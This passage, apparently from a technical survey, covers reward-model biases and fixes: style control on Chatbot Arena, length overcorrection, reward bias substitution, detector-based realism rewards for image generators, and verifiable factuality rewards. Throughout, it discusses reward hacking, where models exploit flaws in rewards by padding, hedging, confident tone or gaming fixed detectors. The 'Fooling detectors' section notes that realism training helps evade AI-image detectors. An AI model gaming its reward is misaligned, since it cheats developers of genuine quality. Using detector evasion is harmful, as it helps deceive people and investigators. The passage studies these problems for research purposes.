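Another approach accepts the votes as they are and estimates how much of a model's success came from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(sA − sB + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two models. The z terms compare their answers on length and on the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and each g is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. For length,

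z = normalized value of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in token count by the total makes it proportional. Before this result is normalized, it is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in style. Suppose model A wins 46% of its contests with model B when their answers are equally long, and 52% when A's answer is one unit longer on the normalized scale. If A's answer is one unit longer in three quarters of the contests and equally long in the rest, A wins 50.5% overall and leads by about 3 Elo points. The regression attributes the difference between 46% and 52% to length, and after that adjustment A trails B by about 28 points.

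LMSYS estimated the weight for length at 0.249, so one extra unit of length raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%. The other three features had weights of 0.031 or less, so one extra unit of any of them raises a 50% chance to at most 51%. The adjustment still changed some models' rankings substantially.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
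| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The weight for lists was 0.031 when LMSYS also controlled for length and 0.111 when it did not. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so without that control the weight for lists included some of the effect of length. Leaving other features out of the regression can cause the same problem.

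LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better, so controlling for length may remove credit the answer deserves. The adjusted rating also depends on votes, so a model still benefits when voters believe its false answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) earlier used a similar regression to correct model judges, and the same objections apply to it.

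Controlling for length and formatting didn't account for other kinds of style. The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, later added controls for emoji and emotional tone, using a model to label the tone of each conversation. With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although this figure doesn't account for differences in quality between the models that wrote them.

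In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more biases in votes from a new type of contest, which starts partway through a user's conversation with one model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its regression to correct for each bias.

Style control corrects a ranking of finished models but doesn't change the votes. A reward model trained on those votes will still learn the voters' preference for length and cheerfulness unless its training makes a similar adjustment.

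### Overcorrection in reward models

Some developers have tried to remove the preference for long answers by curating the training data for their reward models. *One Bias After Another* found that several of these models had come to prefer short answers instead.

For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers collected a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones chose it less often. The repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected in a similar way for lists and sycophancy.

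To correct the bias in either direction, the researchers used the same operation that Anand and colleagues used to remove AI-like style from a language model. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones and removed it before the final layer calculated the reward. This needs little labelled data and no retraining.

The correction reduced the bias and changed accuracy only slightly. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of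 up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

Reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the models' internal direction for doubt reduced this penalty, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

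A related correction shows that such an edit can remove useful information. The researchers tested whether reward models preferred a high-confidence label on questions they could answer correctly. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation between this preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Halving the correction's strength avoided the loss in the second model. Developers therefore have to measure the right strength for each reward model.

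The method did not work for sycophancy. The reward models favored agreement with a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The researchers did not train a language model on any of the corrected rewards.

### Two prompts for one image

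In an ordinary comparison, two images for the same prompt usually differ in both beauty and correctness, so a reward model can often predict the winner from beauty alone. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) added comparisons called CrossPairs to the training data. Each one pairs a single image with two prompts, only one of which matches the image.

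The reason this helps is clear if the reward is split into two parts:

reward = appeal of the image + match between image and prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both sides of a CrossPair use the same image, so the image's appeal cancels out, and the reward model can improve only by judging how well the image matches each text.

Su and colleagues made about 37,000 CrossPairs from existing datasets. They produced wrong prompts by swapping the colours of two objects, exchanging "left" and "right", or changing a count by one. They mixed the CrossPairs with about 120,000 of ImageReward's human comparisons and used them to train a reward model based on Qwen3-2B, a small vision-language model. As a baseline, they trained another reward model on the human comparisons alone.

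| Test | Without CrossPairs | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's choices, ImageReward data | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Predicting people's choices, Pick-a-Pic data | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Choosing the right caption for an image | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Choosing the generated image that fits the prompt | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Correct images from a generator trained on the reward | about 39% | 61.5% |
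| Aesthetic score of that generator's images | 6.42 | 6.42 |

Before any preference training, Qwen3-2B chose the right caption 85.4% of the time. Training on human comparisons alone therefore damaged an ability the model already had, while CrossPairs preserved it. Su and colleagues report a larger loss for HPSv3, but that result is less reliable because they compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whereas Ma and colleagues named Qwen2-VL-7B as its starting point.

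The generator results are the strongest evidence because they show what happens when a model trains on the reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the reward without CrossPairs lowered its score for drawing the right objects, counts and positions from about 46% to 39%, while training on the reward with CrossPairs raised the score steadily.

CrossPairs do not reduce the bias toward polish. Appeal cancels out of every CrossPair, so the human comparisons still determine how much the reward favours polish. This is consistent with the unchanged aesthetic score, which comes from the LAION predictor, the kind of filter that Krea blamed for the AI look. Faithfulness to the prompt did improve. If the farmer's prompt mentioned the scar on her chin, a reward of this kind might help to keep it, but if it didn't, nothing in the prompt would lead the reward to favour the accurate face. ArtifactReward,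 which penalizes visible faults, also adds a second signal to the preference score.

### Why a test set can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias may shift optimization pressure to another feature, an effect they call *reward bias substitution*. The usual tests of a repair can't detect this because they use a fixed set of answers. Many repairs estimate the effect of length on such a set and subtract it, so the length bias disappears on those answers by construction. During training, however, the language model writes its own answers, which may have a different mix of length, confidence and accuracy.

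In a hypothetical example, a reward model gives 1 point for accuracy, 1.5 for a confident tone and 1.2 for length, and a fix removes the points for length. Two language models can each give one of two answers, and training selects whichever scores higher.

| Language model | Possible answer | Reward before repair | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Accurate, short, confident | 2.5 | 2.5 |
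| First | Wrong, long, confident | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Second | Accurate, long, hedged | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Second | Wrong, short, confident | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The repair makes the first model accurate and the second one wrong. The second model's accurate answers were also its longer, more careful ones, so the bonus for length had been offsetting the bonus for confidence. Any test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would give the same result in both cases. A thorough test might detect the bonus for confidence, but it couldn't show which language model that bonus would harm.

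Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version. They kept the reward, repair, test set and β the same and changed only the starting model. The repair succeeded in one case. In the other three, it improved quality but introduced a new bias, introduced a new bias without improving quality, or removed something useful. No score calculated from the test set can distinguish these four outcomes, even one that uses the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

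### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four copies at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
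| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The penalty controlled length as intended, but the model's confidence rose and its TriviaQA accuracy fell. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the repair had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

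How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. But shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer. The penalty was also strong, so a milder one might do less harm. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raised the score by 2.7 points, which equals the gap between two answers when raters would prefer the higher-scoring one about 94% of the time.

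Sycophancy did not change significantly in this run, although it can be linked to length. The researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy in some settings.

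### Published repairs under optimization

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections by using five reward models to choose the best of several answers. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it from the reward. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one model's choices by 3.6 points.

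The other correction came from *One Bias After Another*, which has three researchers in common with this study. The correction kept its gains on four of the five reward models but reduced quality in one setting on the fifth.

A survey of 30 published repairs found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, including the two that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested. Studies of another 12 reported better quality in the optimized outputs but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure how quality changed after optimization. The harm in the length experiment appeared in the stated confidence of the optimized outputs, which no study of the 30 repairs measured. Many of the repairs may still work well despite the missing evidence.

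As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the outputs of the newly trained model. A developer would train one model on the original reward and another on the repaired one, or use each reward to choose the best of several samples. The developer would then compare the two sets of outputs for accuracy and for features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models, because the starting model can change the result. They also ask developers to report the scale of the rewards before and after the repair, because a repair that shrinks every reward weakens optimization just as a larger β would.

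They proved that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart if the developer can measure true quality and has listed every relevant feature. In practice, the test can rule out substitution only among the listed features. Su and colleagues come closer to this standard than most, because they trained generators with and without their repair and measured both correctness and aesthetic score. They didn't report changes in saturation, skin texture or the people shown, so any of these could have shifted unnoticed.

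### When raters can't judge accuracy

Correcting preference data can recover only information that some raters had. Suppose many laboratory directors compare an accurate summary with a more polished one that leaves out the failed runs. One in ten checks the records and chooses the accurate summary, while the rest see only the difference in polish. If a correction completely removes the effect of polish, the rest split evenly and the accurate summary gets 55% of the votes, which is a reward lead of 0.2. Starting from an even split, training with β at 0.1 would raise the accurate summary's share to 88%, so a few informed raters can be enough once the effect of polish is removed.

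If nobody checks the records, the corrected votes split evenly and the reward gap is zero. Training no longer favours the misleading summary, but it doesn't favour the accurate one either. Any feature the correction missed, such as a confident tone, will then determine which summary training favours.

Removing polish can reduce the accuracy of ratings when raters are uninformed and polished answers are more often accurate. Polish may then be the only useful clue these raters have, and a correction that removed its effect entirely would discard it.

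The developer faces the same limit when testing the repaired model, because the same raters would again be judging its appeal. Everyone who voted on the clinic's program saw the same green tick, so no adjustment to their votes could show that the program discards records. To detect that, someone has to run the program on untidy records and count how many arrive.

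## Rewarding realism in images directly

Developers can reward generated images for resembling photographs instead of asking raters which image they like. Photographs contain information about how real things look that raters' votes may lack. Researchers have tried scoring images with detectors of AI-generated images, training the reward model to distinguish reference images from generated ones, and treating the real example as the winner of every comparison. These methods reward realism, so a realistic image that shows the wrong face can still score well.

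### A detector as the rater

A detector of AI-generated images estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, used two detectors as rewards. Their system has a language model that rewrites a short prompt into a detailed one, and an image model, FLUX.1-dev, that follows the rewritten prompt. The reward combines three scores:

- The semantic detector, Forensic-Chat, responds to visible faults such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "real" rather than "fake".
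- The feature detector, OmniAID, responds to traces that viewers rarely notice, such as abnormal noise. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the image is fake.
- Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, scores how well the image matches the prompt, so that the system can't gain realism just by ignoring the request.

These scores have different scales, so the researchers normalized each one within a batch before adding them:

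advantage of an image = sum over the three scores of (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

An image that scores one standard deviation above average on both detectors and 1.5 below average on prompt match has an advantage of 0.5. Training reinforces it even though it follows the prompt poorly, so the prompt-match score limits drift from the request but doesn't prevent it.

GRPO first trains the rewriter while the image model stays fixed. The rewriter produces several versions of a prompt, the image model draws each one, and the image's score becomes the reward for that version. The rewriter learned to add scenic detail, mention flaws, and append phrases such as "shot on iPhone". GRPO then trains the image model while the rewriter stays fixed. At this stage the detectors score only finished images, because the noise in half-finished ones makes the scores unreliable.

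To measure the result, Ye and colleagues built RealBench, a set of 1,000 real photographs with captions. Each model generates images from the captions. GPT-5 then compares these images with real photographs and with other models' images in thousands of pairs, choosing the more realistic image in each. Effort, a detector not used in training, also scores the images.

| Model | HPSv3 score | Wins against real photographs | Effort's "real" score (out of 100) |
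|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 13.58 | 12.6% | 14.9 |
| RealGen without its rewriter | 13.61 | 43.4% | 31.7 |
| RealGen with its rewriter | 11.11 | 50.2% | 38.4 |

FLUX.1-dev scores well on HPSv3 but rarely passes for a photograph, while the full RealGen system scores about 2.5 points lower on HPSv3 and wins four times as often. A high preference score is therefore poor evidence of realism. But training the image model against the detectors (middle row) raised its win rate to 43.4% without lowering its HPSv3 score, so realism and preference scores don't have to conflict. The score dropped when the rewriter was added, perhaps because its prompts include imperfections, which HPSv3 tends to penalize.

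GPT-5 made all of these comparisons, and its judgments of realism may differ from people's. When Ye and colleagues instead trained the same image model on PickScore or HPSv2.1, its win rate against photographs also rose, to 23.0% with PickScore and 19.1% with HPSv2.1, while Effort's score fell slightly. GPT-5 may have been counting general quality as realism.

A win rate of 50% also doesn't mean RealGen's images are indistinguishable from photographs. GPT-5 would produce the same figure if half of them looked obviously fake and the other half more natural than a studio portrait.

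RealBench also includes scores from Forensic-Chat and OmniAID, but both were used as training rewards, so those gains were expected. The gains on Effort and GPT-5 are better evidence that the system learned more than the quirks of two detectors. But detectors can disagree sharply. Forensic-Chat gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 a score of 75.6, second only to the full RealGen, while Effort gave it 5.7, the lowest of any system.

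At least one released model has used the same idea. Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using a detector as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning. The team also removed AI-generated images from the early training data after finding that even a small fraction of them gave the model's images a "plastic" or "greasy" texture.

### A reward model that keeps learning

A fixed detector has fixed weaknesses, and a generator can learn to exploit them. Adv-GRPO, a method from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, updates the reward model during training. The generator, Stable Diffusion 3, learns to raise its PickScore reward, while PickScore learns to tell reference images from the generator's. The loss for the reward model is

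loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

averaged over many images, where R is a score between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the reference image 0.9 and the generated one 0.2, the loss is about 0.33. If it gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the loss is about 2.12.

Mao and colleagues retrain PickScore only when the average score of the generated images rises above that of the reference images, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking. They report that the generated images kept outscoring the reference images throughout training despite the retraining.

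Twelve experts then compared images from different training methods. Although ordinary GRPO and Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore (22.82 and 22.78, up from 21.70), the experts preferred Adv-GRPO's images for quality 70.0% of the time. But the researchers found that optimizing for PickScore, even with Adv-GRPO, tended to sacrifice some quality compared with the original model.

They got better results by replacing PickScore with DINO, a vision model that learned from images without human ratings. They left DINO itself unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it, whose output h separates reference images from generated ones:

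loss = max(0, 1 − h(reference image)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated image))

This loss reaches zero once reference images score above 1 and generated ones below −1. The classifier processes the whole image and randomly chosen patches, so it can respond to texture as well as content. The experts preferred the resulting images to the original model's 72.4% of the time for aesthetics, and to images from ordinary GRPO training on PickScore 93.5% of the time for quality.

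The reference images in these experiments came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the method rewarded resemblance to that model's output. On RealBench, Qwen-Image beat real photographs in only 18.3% of comparisons, and Ye and colleagues describe its skin textures as overly smooth. Mao and colleagues list "richer color saturation" among the benefits of their method. When they used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the generator took on those styles. The method moves a model towards whatever images the developer supplies, so a developer could use unretouched snapshots instead.

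*FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor, has the same limitation, but its results support updating the reward. It trained FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. With a fixed reward model trained on the same kind of data, the generator's HPSv3 score rose from 8.71 to 10.18 after 50 steps but fell back to 8.90 after 400, even as its reward kept rising. With a reward model that kept learning, the score after 400 steps was 10.82. Updating doesn't guarantee stability, though, since one of the method's two versions learned quickly and then collapsed in longer training.

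### Real examples as the winners

Direct preference optimization needs only pairs with a winner and a loser, so a developer can make the real example the winner and skip the rating. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for video in *RealDPO*, because generated people often move unnaturally. They captioned real clips of everyday actions, had a video model generate three clips from each caption, and always made the real clip the winner. They argue that raters couldn't have picked a good winner from the generated clips, because often all of them showed badly coordinated limbs.

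During training, the model tries to reconstruct both clips after the researchers add noise to them. A reference copy of the model does the same. Let the gain on a clip be the reference copy's error minus the trained model's error. For a positive constant k, the loss is

loss = −log σ(k × (gain on the real clip − gain on the generated clip))

The loss falls when the model gets better at reconstructing the real clip and worse at reconstructing its own flawed one. It also falls when the model gets worse at both, as long as it worsens more on the flawed clip. Krea ran into this problem when it used direct preference optimization on images.

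In a user study, RealDPO scored 73.3 for overall quality, compared with 65.6 for the original model and 58.2 for a version trained only to imitate real clips. The researchers converted rankings of five models into these scores, which average 65, so they aren't pairwise win rates. Imitation's low score suggests that contrasting real clips with the model's errors mattered more than the clips alone. A model judge rated RealDPO and the original almost equally on a standard benchmark, passing 89.5% of RealDPO's videos for motion quality and 89.9% of the original model's.

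Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, applied the idea to still images with only 512 pairs. They took professional photographs, found the most eye-catching region of each and had an older image model redraw it. They then labelled the original as preferred over the altered copy. The rest of the picture stayed largely the same, so the two images differed mainly in the faults of the redrawn region. Training on these pairs, after a stage that moved the model towards photographs in general, raised the HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 10.03 to 12.77. Training on 851,000 pairs with human labels raised it to 10.79.

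*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) also starts from a real image but builds both sides of the comparison from it. The method adds noise to the image, then reconstructs it twice, once with a list of wanted attributes and once with unwanted attributes added to that list. The model learns to favour the first reconstruction over the second.

### Contrasting words

A preference model can supply a realism signal without any photographs if the developer changes the question. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, scored each image twice, with a wanted style added to the prompt and then with an unwanted one, and rewarded the difference. For realism, the calculation could be

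reward = score with "realistic photo" added − score with "CG render" added

Suppose a glossy image scores 0.30 and 0.29 with the two phrases, and a plainer one scores 0.28 and 0.24. The glossy image scores higher under the original reward model, but the new reward, which is the first score minus the second, is 0.01 for the glossy image and 0.04 for the plain one. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as saturated colour, cancels out. This method, called SRPO, uses the cancellation to isolate a style, while CrossPairs use it to isolate the match with the prompt.

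Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in five ways, all with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. Direct-Align is SRPO without the contrasting words.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 score | "Excellent" for realism | "Excellent" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
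| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

The four methods that raised the HPSv2.1 score all received fewer top ratings overall than the untrained model. This suggests an error in the learned score, not only a preference for polish among raters. SRPO left the score unchanged, so a developer who chose by HPSv2.1 would have rejected the version that people liked best. With SRPO, top ratings for aesthetics rose from 9.8% to 40.5%, and realism improved too.

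The differences among the low percentages are small. Experts had taught the annotators what criteria to use, so they may have penalized gloss more than HPSv2's original raters would. The large gap between Direct-Align and SRPO is more reliable, because the contrasting words were the main difference between the two methods.

SRPO works only for words that the reward model has learned. Words common in its training data, such as "painting", gave good control, but "Cyberpunk", which was rare there, produced grid-like artifacts. The effect of "Realistic photo" likewise depends on what the reward model has learned to associate with the phrase. When the researchers trained on real photographs instead of generated images, their sample pictures became even more realistic. Tencent has since used SRPO in the final training stage of a released model, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*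 (2025).

### Whose photographs count as real

The photographs used in these methods are not a representative sample of what cameras record. RealBench's photographs come from the internet and free photography sites such as Pixabay and Pexels, where photographers upload work they are proud of. Cheng and colleagues took their clips from Pexels, then filtered them with a model and by hand. The LongCat-Image team discarded any picture that scored below 4.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor.

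Chen and colleagues started with the professional photographs collected for HPSv3, which had already passed an aesthetic filter. They kept those with above-average colourfulness, to remove flat or low-contrast pictures, and then chose the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore. The farmer's snapshot would probably fail all three filters.

This kind of selection can change a collection a great deal. Suppose that 10% of all portraits are retouched, and that a site accepts 60% of the retouched ones and 5% of the rest. Retouched portraits then make up 57% of the site's collection. A reward for resembling that collection would favor smooth skin as if it were typical of human faces, even though every picture began as a photograph.

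The usual scores wouldn't reveal the problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a site for sharing such images, all six of their automatic scores rose further. Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPSv3 score, for example, was 7.33 with the photographs and 8.67 with the AI images. Eighteen people preferred the photograph-trained version of the larger model to its rivals, though that doesn't show that its images were more realistic.

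It is reasonable to filter out images with watermarks or accidental blur. A developer who wanted ordinary realism could remove only those images and keep plain, badly lit ones. None of these experiments compared a model trained on such a collection with one trained on selected photographs.

### Fooling detectors

An inaccurate image can still evade a detector. A generator could add phone-camera noise to a picture of an invented event, leaving the detector less evidence that the image was generated. Detectors also vary widely in accuracy. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) tested several on images from 17 generators, using an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 50%. One detector averaged 85.0% and another 50.3%. The better one ranged from 99.5% on images from CycleGAN, an older generator, to 54.4% on images from Midjourney. A high "real" score may therefore mean only that the detector works poorly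 on that generator's images.

The same training can help people deceive others. RealGen's score on the Effort detector more than doubled although Effort was never used as a reward, so some of its ability to evade detection carried over to a detector it hadn't trained against. The feature detector is a particular concern because it rewards removing traces that viewers rarely notice but investigators could use as evidence. A developer who wants natural skin could keep the semantic detector and drop the feature detector. Detector developers can also retrain on the new images, and Ye and colleagues call the contest a cat-and-mouse game.

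Realism can be the wrong goal even when nobody is deceived. To counter the unwanted photorealism in FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues had a vision-language model compare each new image with the starting model's image for the same prompt. If the new image was more photorealistic against the user's wishes, they cancelled any above-average preference score. Passing this check earned no bonus, so training did not reward exploiting it.

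### Checking an image against a scene

A reward closer to fidelity would compare specific details of the image with a known answer. The simplest checks use the prompt as the answer. GenEval uses an object detector to test whether an image contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) uses GenEval as a training reward. Of its 800 prompts for one model, 160 are about counting and another 160 are about position. Such checks measure faithfulness to the prompt, which matches fidelity to the world only when the prompt describes a real scene correctly.

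Narrow checks can also damage qualities they don't measure. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a reward for legible lettering raised text accuracy from 58% to 91% but made the images less attractive. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports that image quality collapsed severely when two other training methods used the same kind of reward. Mao and colleagues kept the 91% accuracy and improved the images' appearance by adding a score for similarity to a reference image.

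Other checks use general knowledge of how bodies and objects fit together. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARGUS to find structural faults, such as extra fingers, and draw a box around each. ARGUS was rewarded for naming a fault only if its boxes overlapped enough with boxes people had drawn. The researchers then used ARGUS's boxes to lower the image generator's reward at the faulty spots, instead of giving the whole picture one score.

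This works only if the same spot shows the same thing in every image of a GRPO group. Otherwise the training would compare a hand in one image with a patch of background in another. Li and colleagues therefore gave all the images in a group the same early steps, which fix the layout, and introduced random variation only later.

ARGUS, which supplied the reward, measured a rise from 62.2% to 85.6% in the share of FLUX.1-dev's images without structural faults. A separate detector, HumanRefiner, measured a rise from 42.2% to 74.8%, and people preferred the new images 82.5% of the time in a blind study. The gain in normal anatomy is therefore well supported, but a reward of this kind could penalize an accurate picture of a man's hand if he has lost a finger.

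Physical behaviour is harder to check, because the forces in a scene are rarely recorded. Cheng and colleagues describe a related method, RDPO, which aims for physical consistency. It adds controlled amounts of noise to real videos to create both the winning and losing examples. This rewards motion that resembles recorded motion, without calculating whether, for example, a falling cup obeys gravity.

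Simulators avoid the missing-answer problem because they hold a complete description of the scene. *RealityBridge* (2026) turns simulated driving scenes into realistic video. Its developers found that making the video more realistic could slightly alter distant parts of difficult scenes, so they added a second term to the reward:

reward = a × aesthetic score + b × average overlap between object boxes

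An object detector draws boxes around the objects in the simulator's frame and in the realistic version. The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a car's box is 10 units square and the realistic version shifts it sideways by 2, the shared area is 80, the total is 120 and the overlap is 0.67. This shift lowers the reward, however convincing the car looks.

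Of the rewards described here, this one comes closest to measuring fidelity, since it compares the output with a particular scene. But it checks only what the boxes capture, so a traffic light could change from red to green inside its box without penalty. The aesthetic score also still rewards polish.

For the farmer's portrait, the known scene is her own snapshot. The HunyuanImage 3.0 team optimized for identity consistency, among other qualities, and such a reward could help keep the portrait recognizable. But her face may still be recognizable without its scar. Protecting the scar would require comparing small regions of the two faces while allowing for the better light and focus she asked for.

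## Rewarding truth in text and working behaviour in code

Text and code allow some checks that images don't. A developer can look up a claim, run a program, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. A *verifiable reward* is based on such a check rather than on an opinion. This kind of reward improved accuracy in Wen and colleagues' control run, but every check misses something, and a model can learn to gain reward from what it misses.

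### Checking claims against sources

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward on VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. The simplest such reward is factual precision, the share of claims that have support. A model can score well on precision by saying little, because a few safe facts are easier to get right than many, or by drifting off the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

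To counter both problems, the researchers designed a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims and F is the number of supported claims. The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third comes from a model judge that compares the two answers for quality and relevance.

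Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. On precision alone, the short answer scores higher, at 0.91 to 0.78. With λ at 0.1, the long answer scores higher, at 1.156 to 1.149, despite its 10 unsupported claims. By choosing λ, the developer decides how many errors to accept in exchange for more information.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged which answers were more helpful.

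| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Precision | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
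| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

Every version produced more supported claims than the original model, so irrelevance was a bigger problem than brevity. Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision, but the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. For their main model, the researchers rewarded precision and relevance but not detail.

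The relevance term makes the reward depend partly on opinion again, and the same paper shows why that is risky. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than its sister model DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 against 30.7) and had lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%), yet GPT-4o preferred R1's answers 55% of the time.

No human checked the results, and versions of VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final precision scores. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the search can miss the evidence for it.

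### An all-or-nothing check

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler rule. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Padding an answer with true statements can't raise a reward that is already 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on this reward. In biographies, the trained model made 13.6 claims per answer, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so most of the claims it dropped were wrong. Across two tests of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

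When the researchers instead trained the same model on a model judge's rating of overall quality, that share rose to 65.4%. In one example, the judge raised an answer's score by only 0.1 after they corrected its factual error.

A model could earn the full reward by answering every question with "I don't know", which contradicts nothing, but the KL penalty discourages this. Correct answers and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so in the exact solution training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, wrongly 50% and with "I don't know" 10%, training removes the wrong answers and leaves about 80% correct and 20% "I don't know".

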